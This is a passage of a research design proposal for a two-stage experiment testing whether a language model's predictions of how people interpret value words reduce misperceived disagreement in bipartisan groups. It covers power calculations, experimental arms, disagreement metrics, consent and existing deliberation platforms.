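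In the first three rows, people and the model have nearly the same information, though a transcript leaves out tone of voice, so neither can do better just by knowing more. Researchers would randomly assign human predictors to these conditions, pay them for accuracy and let them practice with feedback on other targets. Telling people to imagine the target's point of view probably won't help, given what Eyal and colleagues found, but the instruction is worth testing because most people expect it to help.

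Targets would rate all 40 texts before the conversation, because the conversation might change their minds. The pair could then discuss half of the texts. The other half would show whether the conversation also helps with related questions it didn't cover.

People who see the model's prediction should then guess more accurately than both the model alone and a simple average of its prediction and their own first guess. If they don't, they can't tell when the model is wrong, and a group would do just as well to use the prediction or the average directly.

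Researchers can test the simple baselines without recruiting more participants. They can score each predictor's own reading as if it were a guess about the target. They can do the same with the average reading of other raters, the average for the target's party, and the predictions of a ridge regression on the 25 answers.

The main score would be the average prediction error per target. A second score would compare the predicted difference between two targets with the actual difference, because stage two depends on knowing who disagrees with whom.

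The choice of 200 targets follows from a formula for paired comparisons in Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. For each target, researchers subtract the model's miss from a person's miss. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level. They need about

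$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.2^2}=196$$

targets. There are five human conditions, so one person per target in each would mean 1,000 predictors.

### Stage two: whole groups

Each group of three Democrats and three Republicans would write a short rule containing a value word, such as a rule for how a town should divide a disaster-relief fund "fairly." A group of six is small enough for everyone to speak, but large enough that an even split or a minority of two could go unnoticed.

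Every group would follow the same steps. Members first privately state how they read the value word and guess how each other member reads it. They spend seven minutes with whatever their arm of the experiment provides, then guess again. After a 20-minute discussion, they adopt a text by vote. Finally, they answer the private questions again and apply the adopted text to test cases.

| Arm | What members get for seven minutes |
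|---|---|
| No aid | An unrelated video |
| True readings | What each member answered in private |
| Model predictions | The model's prediction of each member's answer |
| Shuffled predictions | The model's predictions for people in other groups |
| Asking | Time to ask one another what they mean |

Everyone in a group has to be in the same arm, because a member who had seen predictions could pass them on to the others. If people can also move between groups, researchers should randomize whole sessions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) did this with sessions of 6 to 15 people who could switch discussion groups.

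Live experiments on this scale are feasible. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 391 three-person text discussions of US policies. Beforehand, participants spent seven minutes answering reflective questions from an AI, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an unrelated video. The researchers wanted a supporter and an opponent in every group, but opinions about ending federal funding for public broadcasting were so lopsided that 53% of the groups on that topic had no opposing views. The AI improved the quality of discussion in groups with opposing views but made no clear difference in the others.

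Researchers should therefore form the groups in stage two based on members' private readings. Some groups would be evenly split, some would have a minority of one or two, and some would agree. Researchers need the groups that agree because a wrong prediction can make people see a conflict that isn't there. They would then randomly assign the groups of each kind to arms.

### What each comparison isolates

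Comparing outcomes when people are given true readings with outcomes when they are given no aid shows whether accurate information about one another changes anything. If it doesn't, a more accurate model probably won't help either. The difference in outcomes between true readings and model predictions measures the effect of the model's mistakes.

The shuffled predictions come from the same model and look the same as the real ones, but each was made for someone of the same party in another group. Shuffling therefore removes information about the individual while preserving information about the parties. If shuffled and real predictions have the same effect, the effect doesn't depend on the model's information about individual members.

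The researchers have to shuffle predictions between groups. Suppose Ida, from the bicycle cooperative, sees predictions for her five colleagues. If the researchers only swapped these predictions among the colleagues, she would see the same numbers next to different names, and her impression of how many people disagree with her would not change.

Shuffled predictions may also have an effect compared with no aid, for example by reminding people that others can read a word differently. If so, a printed reminder could give a group the same benefit.

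The asking arm needs no AI, so a group that can spare seven minutes has little reason to use a model that does worse than asking. The model could still be useful where asking is impractical, such as when members are absent or the group has 200 people.

People may also react to the source of the information. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three senior members and one junior. When an AI passed on the junior member's views, the senior members discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine. If members of the proposed groups knew which information came from AI, they might trust true readings more just because of the source. To avoid this, all three displays could carry the same label, "Based on answers that participants gave earlier," which is true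 of each. A later experiment would have to test what happens when people know they are seeing a model's predictions.

### Measuring disagreement, real and perceived

Suppose members place their reading on a scale from 0 to 10. In the cooperative, 0 would mean equal shares and 10 would mean pay based entirely on work. Let $r_i$ be member $i$'s own reading and $g_{ij}$ this member's guess about member $j$. In a group of six, the main outcomes for each member are

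$$\text{actual disagreement: }A_i=\frac15\sum_{j\ne i}|r_j-r_i|$$

$$\text{perceived disagreement: }P_i=\frac15\sum_{j\ne i}|g_{ij}-r_i|$$

$$\text{signed gap: }G_i=P_i-A_i$$

The gap is positive when a member overestimates disagreement and negative when they underestimate it. Ida, Jonas and Kofi are at 0, and Lena, Marek and Nora are at 10, so the actual disagreement is 6 for each. If Ida thinks everyone is at 0, her perceived disagreement is 0 and her gap is −6.

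Someone can have a gap of zero and still misjudge most of the group. If Ida thinks that Jonas, Kofi and Lena are at 10 and that Marek and Nora are at 0, her perceived disagreement is 6 and her gap is zero, although she is right only about Lena. Researchers should therefore also report the average miss per person, $\frac15\sum_{j\ne i}|g_{ij}-r_j|$, which is 8 here.

Affective polarization is each member's warmth toward their own party minus their warmth toward the other party, both on a scale from 0 to 100:

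$$F_i=W_i^{\text{own}}-W_i^{\text{other}}$$

Researchers should report the two ratings separately as well, since $F_i$ also falls when people cool toward their own side.

The last outcome shows whether the group has agreed on more than wording. After the vote, each member privately applies the adopted text to $K$ test cases, such as whether a household that was insured should get less from the relief fund. If $y_k$ of the six answer yes in case $k$, the share of pairs who give the same answer is

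$$C=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{y_k(y_k-1)+(6-y_k)(5-y_k)}{30}$$

A unanimous group scores 1 and an evenly split group scores 0.4, the lowest possible score. The test should use cases on which a pilot sample disagreed, because any text would produce agreement on easy ones. People who weren't at the discussion could also apply the text. If the members agree with one another but outsiders don't, the members share an understanding that they haven't written down.

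### The same fall can be a correction or a new mistake

Perceived disagreement falls by the same amount in all the invented groups below. The average member thinks the others are 6 points away at the start and 3 points away at the end.

| Actual disagreement, before and after | Signed gap, before and after | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | +3 and 0 | Members corrected an exaggerated picture |
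| 6 and 6 | 0 and −3 | Members had the right picture and now overestimate agreement |
| 4.5 and 4.5 | +1.5 and −1.5 | Members replaced one error with an equal one in the other direction |
| 6 and 3 | 0 and 0 | Members really moved closer and noticed it |

If a study recorded only perceived disagreement, all four would look like the same success. Averages over many groups can mislead too. If half the groups in an arm resembled the first row and half the second, the average gap would go from +1.5 to −1.5, as in the third row. Researchers should therefore report how the gaps vary between groups and how large they are regardless of sign.

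Repeating a survey can change people's answers. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two international online deliberations with nearly 8,000 participants in total. Opinions consistently converged among people who only answered the surveys twice. Among those who deliberated, opinions converged on some issues and spread out on others. Without a comparison group that answers the same questions but sees no predictions, researchers could mistake the convergence caused by repeating the survey for an effect of the predictions.

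Goyal and colleagues also measured whether people kept their rank when ordered from lowest to highest opinion. If everyone moves halfway to the average, disagreement shrinks but the order stays the same. If some skeptics and supporters switch sides, the order changes, even if disagreement is as large as before. The order changed more among those who deliberated than in the survey-only group on 97% of the questions in one event and 93% in the other. In stage two, this measure would help separate a general drift towards the middle from individual changes of mind.

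Convergence isn't always a good result. *Deliberative Distortions* distinguishes the effects of better information from the effects of social dynamics, such as members adopting the views of the more educated or affluent people in the group. Stage two should therefore record who moved towards whom. If everyone moves towards the one lawyer in the group, the members may agree on the test cases without understanding each other any better.

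### How many groups

Members of a group influence one another, so six people in one discussion provide less evidence than six people in six discussions. *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments* (Fu, Samii and Wang, 2026) examines this problem in experiments that assign people to groups at random. If members don't affect one another, researchers can analyze them as individuals. If they do, the margins of error have to allow for similarity within groups. In the proposed design, even the guesses members make before the discussion need this allowance, because all six see information about the same people, and a wrong prediction about Lena misleads all her colleagues.

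For two arms of independent people, the number needed per arm to detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations with 80% power is

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

which gives about 393 people for $d=0.2$. Researchers multiply this by the design effect, which for groups of size $m$ with a within-group correlation of $\rho$ is

$$1+(m-1)\rho=1+5\times0.1=1.5$$

Each arm therefore needs about 590 people, or 98 groups, and the five arms together need about 2,940. Ignoring the correlation would make the margins of error about 18% too narrow.

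The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, so the trial would need between 393 and 786 people per arm. A discussion that brings members closer together could raise the correlation, so a pilot should estimate it. Groups of three would need only about 470 people per arm, but they can't be split evenly.

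An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a reasonable target. Naqvi and colleagues report that in their field, health education, two active treatments often differ by only 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. They advise treating published effects as upper bounds, because studies with larger effects are more likely to get published. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who reflected with the AI reported 0.15 standard deviations more empathy for opponents than those who reflected in writing. Detecting a difference that small would take about 1,050 people per arm.

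The required sample size also depends on the number of comparisons. If the researchers plan four main comparisons and divide the 5% significance level equally among them, each arm needs about 840 people, or 140 groups. Each group gets only one score for agreement on the test cases, so 98 groups per arm would be enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but not 0.2.

Some recruits will also drop out. Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people, of whom 1,253 reached the stage at which groups formed and 1,173 finished in complete groups. One dropout spoils the data of five others in a group of six, compared with two others in a group of three. If people dropped out at the same rate, the smaller version of stage two, with 98 groups per arm, would need about 3,900 recruits.

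Simulations could help researchers choose topics before they spend this money. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated an existing study of foreign-policy decisions. In five of six group comparisons, the treatment moved simulated and human groups in the same direction. But in other studies, simulated groups have tended to agree too much, so they are a poor guide to how much real members would disagree.

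### Separating information from persuasion and politeness

Information changes what Ida believes about Lena, while persuasion changes what Ida herself thinks is fair. If Ida moves from 0 to 4 and knows that Lena is at 10, both the actual and the perceived distance between them fall from 10 to 6, and the gap between those two distances stays at zero. If Ida stays at 0 and learns where Lena stands, only the perceived distance changes. Researchers can distinguish persuasion from information because members report their own readings as well as their guesses. The guesses members make just before the discussion are especially useful because nobody has argued for anything yet. Even then, a member who sees that the other five disagree with her may give in to the majority, so members should also state their own reading again at that point.

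Tests also need to measure people's positions separately from their feelings toward the other side. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested a chatbot on 811 people. The chatbot argued for moderate positions on US support for Ukraine, and it reduced polarization of opinion by about 20 percentage points compared with a chatbot that confirmed people's views. The effect was still there a month later, but most measures of affective polarization hardly changed.

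Participants may also report what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone who has just learned that opponents are closer than expected can guess that they are supposed to feel warmer toward them. Participants who see shuffled predictions get much the same hint, so comparing them with participants who see real predictions removes most of this problem. It also helps to measure choices that cost participants money, such as whether to donate part of a bonus to a charity the other side supports.

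Members who are paid for accurate guesses can repeat the numbers they saw without believing them. Researchers should therefore also ask them to guess about situations the display didn't cover. If Ida has understood that Lena favors pay based on work, she should be able to predict how Lena would divide a bonus for overtime.

### Follow-up and consent

A month later, members would rate their warmth toward the parties, guess one another's readings again and apply the adopted text to new cases. The effects will probably have faded. In the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, about a third of the average reduction in dislike remained after two weeks. If an effect of 0.2 standard deviations shrank to a third, detecting the remainder would take nine times as many people, or about 5,300 per arm. A follow-up with 590 people per arm could detect a large lasting effect but couldn't rule out a small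 one.

Members of the shuffled arm receive false information about real people. The consent form should warn everyone that some of the information may be wrong, and researchers should correct it as soon as the session ends. The correction would compromise the shuffled arm's follow-up, but leaving people misinformed about one another for a month would be worse.

People should also agree specifically to having a model predict their views. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) trained models to imitate how real users of X reply, and acknowledges that these users did not explicitly consent. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) calls models of people "shadow twins" when they are built from data collected without meaningful consent. It also warns that institutions may consult a simulation instead of the people concerned, because real participation is slower and more likely to meet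 resistance.

In the proposed experiment, members would know before they sign up that others may see predictions about them. They would use pseudonyms, and could see and delete the predictions about them afterwards. The texts should avoid subjects on which a wrong prediction could humiliate someone. Researchers should ask for consent before they assign members to arms, so that refusals can't make the arms differ. They should also report how many people refuse, since people with unusual views may be the least willing to let a model predict those views.

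### What existing tools can measure

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) offer a way to test how AI changes people's own positions. They used 65 policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens had read balanced material, discussed the proposals in small groups and questioned experts. In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans each chatted alone with one of six models. Three quarters were assigned to discuss a policy topic, and the rest discussed travel. On average, the policy chats moved opinions in similar directions to the deliberative polls, while the travel chats did not.

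Average opinion can shift by the same amount whether disagreement grows or not. If two people at 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale moved to 5 and 7, or to 2 and 10, the average would rise by one point in both cases. The deliberative polls reduced the typical spread of opinions by 0.13 points. After the chats, the spread grew by 0.11 points on US political questions and 0.10 on questions about AI, though this increase was not clearly larger than in the travel group. The polls also brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together, while the chats left the distance about the same.

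Researchers could use the 65 proposals in stage two to test whether a perspective model shifts members' own opinions the way deliberation does. *DeliberationBench* can't show whether people understand one another better, because participants never met or guessed what others thought, and the instructions encouraged them to explore their own views. Its practice of instructing chatbots not to reveal their model or company is worth copying, because it is meant to keep attitudes to a brand from influencing the results.

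*DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source website for public consultations. Organizers combine ready-made modules, such as rating scales, comments that others can vote on, and an AI that asks participants about their opinions. A module called Face of the Crowd shows how everyone's answers are distributed. It comes close to the true-readings arm, but it doesn't show what each member answered.

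In an experiment on whether the military should be used against peaceful protesters, people who saw the Face of the Crowd display agreed more across party lines on protecting protest. They were also more willing to sign a petition or contact a representative. They may have learned that others shared their view, or gone along with a visible majority. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people to guess the other participants' views before and after seeing the display.

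*Beyond argumentation* reports two other experiments on the site, with 5,000 people in total. Participants either answered an AI's questions about their own arguments or did something else, such as having an AI correct their grammar. Answering the questions led people with extreme views on guns and mental illness to moderate those views. In the second experiment, which covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, it also increased donations across party lines. Results on whether the effects lasted a month were mixed.

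These experiments are a good model for control groups. Braley et al. (2025), in the registration *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, planned a comparison that also included people who just waited for two minutes. Participants marked their position on a slider from −5 to 5. The plan assigned individuals rather than groups to conditions, which suits a task that people do alone. This design can measure whether someone's view becomes more moderate, but not whether six people who adopt a text mean the same thing by it.

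Tests could also use longer exchanges. *Beyond Moderation* describes a test on an online deliberation platform in which an AI wrote consensus statements between rounds of discussion and participants voted on them. Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes. Adding private test cases to such a study would show whether those who voted for a statement also agreed on what it required.

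Stage two needs a live chat among participants, which the modules listed by Pei and colleagues don't include. *Deliberate Lab* (2025) presents a platform for real-time experiments with people and AI, and Li and colleagues used it for their three-person discussions. Researchers could run stage two there and add the guesses about other members, the five arms and the test cases.
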